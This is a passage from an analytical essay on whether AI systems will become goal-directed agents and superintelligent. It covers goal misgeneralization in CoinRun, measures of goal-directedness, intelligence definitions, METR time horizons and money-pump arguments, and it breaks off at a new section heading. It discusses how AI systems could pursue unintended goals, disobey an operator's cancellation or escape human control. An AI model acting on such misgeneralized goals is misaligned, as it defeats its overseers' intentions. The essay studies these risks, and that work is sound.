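In a comment on jbkjr's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Dennett's account cannot support the usual arguments about dangerous AI. According to these arguments, a system will do something new once people put it to use, and in the worst case it will cause human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. On Dennett's account, this means that the intentional stance will reliably predict its behaviour, but that doesn't explain why the stance should keep working in circumstances so unlike those in which it has worked so far. Shah thought that the explanation had to come from elsewhere, such as the details of how the system works, trends in experiments, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

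The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale. A thousand deliveries might make us confident that the vaccine system wants to get vaccine to the hospital, but it would have made the same deliveries if it wanted to carry out the dispatcher's current instructions. The two desires lead to different behaviour only when the dispatcher cancels a delivery. If this has never happened, the record gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

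jbkjr replied that we can require a good interpretation to predict behaviour in new circumstances too. This is a reasonable definition, but we can't know beforehand which interpretations meet it without further assumptions about how the system works. jbkjr said as much, and Shah agreed. They ended up with a division of labour, in which Dennett explains what we mean by "agent" and somebody else has to show that a given system will go on being one.

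Richard Ngo thinks that the definition itself should refer to a system's cognition. The intentional stance works on people because we already know roughly what people want, but we don't know this about a neural network with a trillion connection strengths. Utility functions don't help either, since practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Ngo also points out that a system can be bad at achieving what it is trying to achieve, which makes its actions a poor guide to its aim. He therefore looks for six abilities that come in degrees: self-awareness, planning, choosing actions for their consequences, sensitivity to large-scale outcomes, coherence and flexibility.

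Ngo's example of going out for coffee shows why the form of a goal matters. Ordering ten coffees would make someone slightly more certain of getting one, but hardly anyone does this, even when they can easily afford it, because people think "get a coffee" and not "maximise the probability that I have a coffee". On an ordinary morning both goals lead to the same order, but the second could lead to very strange behaviour in a system with more options.

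Interpretationists can accept much of this. Dung thinks agency is "far from exhausted" by predictability, and distinguishes two kinds of control that can produce the same behaviour. In goal-directed control, the system represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them. In habitual control, it has learned to value the action itself. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by making a food unattractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it. This behavioural test works because it creates a situation in which the two kinds of control lead to different actions.

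Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider the inner workings of language models. They argue that these models represent the world, and they treat this as a matter of degree, so a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a small extent. But having beliefs and desires also requires robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive under several views, including interpretationism. A model that pursues an aim in one conversation and drops it in the next is hard to interpret as having that aim. Interpretationism can therefore set strict conditions for having goals, but it gives no reason to expect that a future model will meet them.

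### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level.

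During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behaviour and earned the same reward. The agent's behaviour therefore underdetermined its goal, because both hypotheses fitted everything it had done but gave different predictions about what it would do next. The case resembles Goodman's green and grue emeralds, except that neither hypothesis is contrived. An observer who took the intentional stance would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the agent wanted coins, since getting them was its apparent purpose.

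Moving the coin ruled out one hypothesis but left others, such as that the agent was heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to say that it chose wrongly.

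Scores alone would have hidden much of this. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that cycled at random through moves to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin was often in the way, so the agent's score need not mean that it was trying, even clumsily, to collect coins. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

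Varied training can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better with moved coins when just 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters already knew which two goals they wanted to separate. The builders of the vaccine system would have to think to include cancelled deliveries in its training, along with every other situation in which the intended goal and some easier one lead to different behaviour.

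### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a formula. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising that function. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1.

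We cannot simply assume that the mouse always chooses correctly, because a clumsy mouse may also want cheese. So for each level of success that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random pattern of choices that achieves it. These patterns are the predictions that the utility function makes for mice of varying competence. They then find the pattern that best predicts the real mouse, and work out how much better it does than guessing:

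*MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(D | observations) − ln (1/n) ) ]*

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here π is the system's policy, meaning its actual pattern of choices, and *q* ranges over the most random policies for the chosen utility function. The sum is over the system's decisions *D*, each with *n* available actions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The result is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

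If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best *q* does so too. The score is

*0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37*

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because it avoids the cheese just as reliably. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score. If the system's choices do not affect the outcome, the score is zero.

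When we don't know a system's goal, we can score its behaviour against a whole class of utility functions and take the highest result. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the area, the best policy's score for the true goal fell, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The highest score over all the utility functions stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares, and the goal of reaching those particular squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal the experimenters had set.

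In CoinRun, the measure would have given no warning. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same event, so both goals get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how well a utility function predicts behaviour only in the situations that actually occur, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads to different parts of the environment.

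The score also depends on which variables we consider. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions if we allow every possible utility function. It would therefore be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with odd cases. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. It has no best move, so we can't tell it from a mouse that is wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so a mouse that seeks black holes behaves like one that doesn't care about them.

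The measure gives zero in the first case, and also in the second if we describe the mouse's moves as having no effect on the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the result depends on how we choose to describe the situation, and that a score of zero does not show that the mouse has no goal. But MacDermott and colleagues regard their score as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that certain variables provide, and say that a system may be goal-directed even when that evidence is missing. We also can't tell whether a man locked in an empty room likes cheese, but that is hardly a defect in our concept of liking cheese.

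Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or be content to claim it for later. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal that has made no difference so far. CoinRun is a real experimental example of this problem. Varying the situation can distinguish any two of these descriptions, but there are endlessly many, and the measure can compare only those that somebody thought to include.

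Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice seeking the same cheese. If one sees the other heading away from the smell, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning in a similar way. MacDermott's measure treats the rest of the world as something that does not reason about the agent in return. Methods from game theory can deal with several reasoners, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This practical limit matters because companies increasingly run AI agents in large teams.

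These objections show that a goal-directedness score belongs to a system together with a set of candidate goals and a range of situations. Once we have fixed these, the score is as objective as Dennett said the success of a prediction was. But we can't assume that the score will still apply to the system in situations outside that range. Rajcic and Søgaard propose running realistic simulations and watching what the systems do in them, without trying to measure goals. They admit that such simulations may become a poor guide as people find new uses for AI.

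### What behaviour can prove about a new environment

Even if we know what a system wants, we may be unable to predict what it will do, because we don't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much remains uncertain. Their main results rest on assumptions that are generous to the observer:

- The system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always took the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
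- Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The observer knows the system's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability of every result of each action in that environment.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. Two of the types have a certain blood pressure. Both recover with B, but only one recovers with A. Each treatment works for one of the other three types. Overall, B works for 60 per cent of patients and A for 40 per cent, so the system prefers B.

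Now the hospital uses the system for patients on a second drug, which brings everyone to that level of blood pressure. Nothing changes for the two types of patient who were already at that level, but nobody has seen how the other three respond there. The system's past choices don't reveal what it believes about this. In one causal model that fits all the observations, B will now work for 80 per cent of patients and A for 20 per cent. In another, B will work for 40 per cent and A for 80 per cent, so a system with that model will switch to A.

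We can calculate bounds on Δ, the system's estimate of B's advantage over A. The two familiar types make up 40 per cent of patients, and half of them recover only with B, which contributes 0.2 to Δ. The other 60 per cent could contribute anything from −0.6, if they all recover only with A, to +0.6, if they all recover only with B. So Δ lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Because this range includes negative values, we can't be sure that the system would choose B.

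Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for ruling out an action. In a simple case like this one, let *p* be the proportion of observed patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the recovery rates among them. We can rule out A exactly when

*p × (r(B) − r(A)) > 1 − p*

Here the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. With the same recovery rates, *p* would have to be more than two-thirds. Two recovery rates can't differ by more than 1, so *p* always has to be more than half, which means the "new" situation must already have been the usual one.

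Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range. The range widens when the assumptions are less generous:

| What the observer can assume | Range for Δ |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions above | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The system's beliefs about the old environment may be slightly wrong | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
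| The system's idea of health may have nothing to do with the official measure | −1 to 1 |

The last row means that the observer knows nothing. The observer also knows nothing if the system learns that the environment has changed but not how, whatever the system did before.

Prediction is still possible despite these results, because the bounds allow for every causal model that fits the observations, including bizarre ones that training would be unlikely to produce. Someone who knew which models were likely to result from training could predict much more. But that knowledge is the kind of extra information Shah asked for, and it would have to come from somewhere other than the system's record.

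### Looking inside

If several goals or beliefs fit a system's behaviour, we might find out which one it has by examining its internal workings. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the structure of the system's causal model can narrow their bounds. Researchers can also test what part of a network does by changing it. In Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, researchers found activity that seemed to represent the position on the board. When they altered this activity, the network's predictions changed as though the board position were different, which is good evidence that it was using the representation. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention later work suggesting that Othello-GPT also relies on a collection of rules of thumb, so the board representation does not fully explain how it chooses moves.

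The board position is more like a belief than a goal. Langosco and colleagues looked for something closer to a goal in their CoinRun agent, which had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. This would have been a useful warning that the agent had not learned to value coins.

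But the critic's estimates would have misled us about the agent's goal. They were highest just in front of the end wall, suggesting that the agent would stop there or come back, when in fact it kept going through the permeable wall. The critic had helped to train the actor, yet the two had learned different things. So if we find something inside a system that looks like a goal, we still have to show that it controls what the system does, and that it will do so in the new situation.

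Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is always a goal to find. Different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so a method that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it represents only something yellow. They cite research on mice whose brain cells seemed to track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal may reach a goal without representing it.

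They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from the connection strengths which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect goals to have an obvious signature, though the networks only sorted data points into classes. The test has little bearing on methods that change a network's activity and observe the effect, as the Othello researchers did.

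Ngo's definition therefore also assumes that we can recognise planning, or a concern for consequences, in a system built very differently from a brain. Dennett cautions that behaviour can have the pattern of beliefs and desires without any matching pattern inside the brain, and this caution applies to AI systems too. But if researchers found a mechanism that steered an existing system through many varied situations, they would have a reason, which behaviour alone could not provide, to expect similar behaviour wherever that mechanism still operated.

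When nobody has built a system yet, we have to judge its goals by what its training is likely to produce. CoinRun shows that knowing what the training rewards is not enough to predict this.

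## General intelligence beyond the human range

A system with a harmful goal is dangerous only if it can pursue that goal. Many predictions about AI therefore assume that some future system will be far more intelligent than any person. People formed the concept of general intelligence by comparing humans with one another, so this assumption extends the concept both to a new kind of thing and to levels above the human range.

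### A pattern across people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests, and that *g* predicts how well they do in education and at work.

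To give someone a score for *g*, a psychologist expresses each test result as a distance from the average, then adds up the results with a weight *v* for each test that depends on how the tests correlate:

*g score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …*

*z = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. The averages, standard deviations and weights all come from a population. If one machine gets 80 in arithmetic and 60 in vocabulary, we can't calculate a correlation from those two scores, just as we can't tell from one person's height and weight whether taller people are heavier. We could compare the machine with an existing population, but the result would depend on which one we chose. If it scores 90 on a test where people average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, it is two standard deviations above the human average, but if other machines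 average 95 with a standard deviation of 5, it is one standard deviation below theirs.

*g* also leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost any adult can follow a conversation at dinner or recognise a friend from behind. Tests of these abilities would barely separate one adult from another, so they would contribute almost nothing to *g*. A machine with a very high score might still lack these abilities.

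The pattern doesn't prove that clever people have more of some single thing. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a cause that would explain it, such as faster processing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation in 1916, that each test draws on many small abilities and the tests correlate because they share some of them.

AI researchers have found a similar pattern among language models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent among 19 models on five benchmarks. Newer models are better at everything, which explains part of this, and Krakauer's figure fell to 77 per cent when he allowed for release dates.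 Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers aim at the same benchmarks.

The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent after September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence at most. Krakauer's scale has the same limitation as human *g*, since he set 0 at the weakest model in his sample and 100 at the strongest.

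### The same score by different means

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A test can be valid for one population but not another. Suppose a person and a language model each get 18 out of 20 on a multiplication test. The person worked out the answers, but 18 of the questions had appeared in the model's training text. Given twenty new questions, the person gets 18 again and the model gets 4. The original test measured the person's skill at multiplication but the model's familiarity with the questions. A test can also underestimate a model's skill. For example, a model that multiplies well might fail because the questions are presented as blurred photographs.

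What the multiplication test lacks is *measurement invariance*, meaning that a test measures the same thing in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains it with a standard model of test scores, which in simplified form is:

*x = ν + λθ + ε*

Here *x* is the observed score, θ the trait, λ how strongly the trait affects the score, ν the score of someone at zero on the trait, and ε random error. Full invariance requires ν, λ and the size of the errors to be equal in both populations. If ν is 0 for people but 15 for models, because models have memorised the common questions, a score of 18 reflects far less skill in a model than in a person.

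Psychologists' questionnaires often fail this test when given to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews attempts to give models human personality tests. Some models agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers were consistent by one common statistical check, but did not group into the five traits found in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks and sometimes contradicted it.

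Ability tests are easier to justify, because the answer to a multiplication problem is right or wrong no matter who or what calculates it. But people who test a model's mathematical ability usually want to predict how it will do on problems outside the test, and for that they need to know how it got its answers.

### Definitions that cover non-humans

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without starting from people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's expected performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

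*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ*

In this formula, π is the agent, *V* is the total reward it can expect in an environment, and *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is three bits long has a weight of 1/8, compared with 1/1024 for one that needs ten bits.

The definition applies to a thermostat, a person and a machine that nobody has built. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a scale that runs from simple adaptive agents up to AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because they depend on *K*, which is incomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that finding the shortest program would require knowing which programs ever finish running.

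The scores also depend on the *reference machine*, the basic computer on which the programs run. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes *K* by no more than a fixed amount, whatever we are describing. But *K* is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Suppose agent A succeeds only in a maze and agent B only in a market, each with a reward of 1. If the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the market 10, A scores 1/8 and B scores 1/1024. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

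A more practical worry is that the formula extends the word "intelligence" to everything but gives almost no weight to any particular place where we would want to use it. A program that described a real city would be millions of bits long, so the vaccine-delivery system could double its success there without visibly changing its score.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that addresses the multiplication example. Krakauer summarises his complaint about benchmarks: they measure skill, and developers can buy skill with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Very roughly:

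*intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)*

Intelligence can be defined as how much skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. The measure seems close to what we want to know when we ask how a system will cope with the unfamiliar, but prior knowledge and experience are hard to quantify. A language model has read more than any person could, while a person starts with whatever evolution built into the brain, and there is no agreed way to express both in the same units. A system could also learn inefficiently and still be formidable, if a company could afford the data.

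*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) deliberately returns to a human standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a detailed account of how human test scores group together, and adapts human tests for each ability. The tests give an AI a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 means AGI.

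*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with a precise comparison group and a century of experience in building tests. The approach also exposes uneven profiles, such as great knowledge combined with poor long-term memory. But the list comes from studies of how people differ, so it may leave out abilities that all people share, and the tests still need measurement invariance. The scale also stops at 100 per cent, so a system that matches an educated adult in everything would get the same score as one that vastly outperforms all humans.

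### What the forecasters are forecasting

Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google, and his forecasts use a definition based on what people can do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that "minimal AGI" means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. To pass his proposed test, a system must first succeed at all of these tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. In September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg was still comfortable with a 50 per cent chance by 2028. He also said it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done.

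Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a much higher standard for AGI. In a January 2026 interview quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said it must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of an Einstein or a Picasso, and must also be able to control a body. He thought this was five to ten years away. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

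Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction.

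Different definitions account for some of the spread in forecasts. Legg expects "full AGI", which covers feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. A system could also do what most people can do and still be worse than a good tax lawyer, or be better than the lawyer but cost twenty times as much. But Hassabis's target looks at least as demanding as the panel's, and his date is about twenty years earlier. His forecast also moved by several years between January and October, with no reported change in his definition. He and the panel seem to disagree about the pace of progress as well as the definition of AGI.

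### Measuring AI in human hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50 per cent time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for the way a model's success falls as the human time rises, and read off the time at which it succeeds half the time. The curve has the form

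*P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)*

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The hours measure the difficulty of the task for people, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues for a year, the horizon will be

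*27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours*

or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be about 89 hours. Slow forecasts have done badly so far. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the best horizon at 80 per cent reliability, a stricter measure, to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

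It is less clear what "270 hours" would mean. Finding out how long tasks take people is already difficult. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more that it was using in January, and estimated the rest. Timing two people on each of fifty 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours, more than thirteen years of full-time work for one person. If METR relies on estimates instead, a 270-hour horizon would refer to tasks that somebody thinks would take an expert 270 hours. Tasks that no expert can do have no human time to measure or estimate.

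Even a measured time depends on whom we time. A programmer who doesn't know the field may spend the first hundred hours learning it, while a specialist starts work at once. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The projection could then be anywhere from about 120 to 620 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, that could change the trend too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

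Estimates for individual models are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Comparing the new November tasks with the old ones assumes that both give consistent results wherever both apply, which is Chang's condition of overlap.

A tenfold increase in the time humans need for a task does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty similarly levels off somewhere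 between 27 and 270 hours or rises steeply.

The tasks are also neater than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 to 41 times as long. The comparison is imperfect because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the easy ones or the hard ones. But a gap that size is a good reason not to equate a horizon of 270 hours with seven weeks of an employee's work.

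### Superintelligence as more of the same

"Superintelligence" usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. The word suggests that intelligence is a quantity and that a future system will have much more of it than people do.

At chess we can make sense of this. Leaving draws aside, we can give each player a strength *s* such that

*P(A beats B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))*

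A level of playing strength can exist even if nobody plays at it. A program with a thousand times the world champion's strength will win a thousand games against the champion for each one it loses. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis is sceptical of most measures of AI ability but accepts that such strengths have a true zero and meaningful multiples. The best programs now never lose to people, so their games against people can't be used to measure how much stronger they are. But weaker programs that sometimes lose to people could connect the two ranges, as silver was meant to connect Wedgwood's two scales.

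Legg and Hutter's formula gives any agent a score for general intelligence, once we have chosen a reference machine. We can also compare an AI system with humans without a score. If it does every intellectual task at least as well as the best person, and many of them better, it is ahead of us however we weight the tasks. A system that designed better drugs, won more lawsuits and wrote better software than any human team would be just as impressive if psychologists couldn't agree on its IQ.

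These arguments support a ranking, but "much more" is a claim about amount. Gregory Lewis argues that measuring amounts requires an interval scale, on which each additional unit is the same amount of improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, but he thinks none yet exists for AI. If we took time horizons as amounts of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, would be larger than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suspects that time horizons grow exponentially mostly because the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. A capabilities index that combines many benchmarks produces a straighter line, but the spacing between models depends on an assumption about how ability translates into test scores.

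Ranking by intelligence also fails if a system is better than us at most things and worse at a few, because whether it is more intelligent then depends on how much those few matter. This objection is weaker for systems in the distant future, which might no longer be worse than us at anything. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee that abilities will rise together, and the correlations between abilities in today's models are evidence only about systems built in similar ways.

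Many predictions of danger can hold without specifying how much more capable a system is than humans. If a system is better than any defender at finding flaws in software, it may break into a computer whether it is twice as good or a thousand times as good. But a large enough lead in intelligence would not necessarily let it achieve every goal. A very strong chess program can still lose if it starts without its queen, and its strength in ordinary games doesn't tell us how many pieces it can give up and still win. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will escape human control has to say which abilities it will use and what resources it will have.

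In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes OpenAI's figures but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training. Pachocki reports that models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The measure is precise, and we can extend the curve to 0.70 and estimate when a model will get there, but we cannot infer from that number what else the model will be able to do.

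## Theorems and training pressures as reasons to expect agents

People who expect future AI systems to be agents have looked for reasons that do not depend on observing those systems. One argument is mathematical. A system's choices are *coherent* if they fit together as if they maximised one utility function. According to the argument, a system whose choices are not coherent will throw away things it values, and a capable system will not keep doing this. Another argument is that companies train AI systems to finish long tasks, because customers pay for finished work, and that pursuing a goal is a good way to finish a task.

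### The utility theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. A lottery, in their sense, is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90 per cent chance that the vaccine arrives on time and a 10 per cent chance that it spoils. Let *pX + (1 − p)Z* stand for a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise, where *p* is neither 0 nor 1. The theorem has four axioms:

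- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers *pX + (1 − p)Z* to *pY + (1 − p)Z*.
- *Continuity*: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

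An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose on-time delivery has a utility of 1 and spoiled vaccine has a utility of 0. If the vaccine system is indifferent between a late delivery and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of on-time delivery and a 40 per cent chance of spoilage, late delivery has a utility of 0.6. The system must then prefer a certain late delivery to a fifty-fifty gamble between on-time delivery and spoilage.

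The theorem is beyond dispute, but it does not show that any person or machine satisfies the axioms. To apply it to future AI, we need a reason to think that capable systems will satisfy them.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual reason is the money pump. Suppose a system prefers van A to van B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay £1 to swap for the van it prefers. It starts with A and £10, and a dealer offers it one trade after another.

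| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | £10 |
| 1 | A and £1 | C | £9 |
| 2 | C and £1 | B | £8 |
| 3 | B and £1 | A | £7 |

After one round the system has the van it started with and is £3 poorer. After three rounds it has £1 left. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses cases like this to argue that breaking the axioms is irrational, because an otherwise rational agent could pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew which trades were coming.

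In the AI debate, the argument usually takes this form:

1. Unless we can represent a system as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect the system cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced systems as maximising expected utility.

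Writers have often said that "coherence theorems" establish the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems they cite and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some people can be led into a set of bets that is sure to lose, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The case for the first premise therefore rests on money-pump arguments, which need assumptions of their own.

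Even the money pump with the vans doesn't establish transitivity, because it works only on a system whose preferences form a cycle. A system that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle the dealer could exploit.

### Refusing one trade

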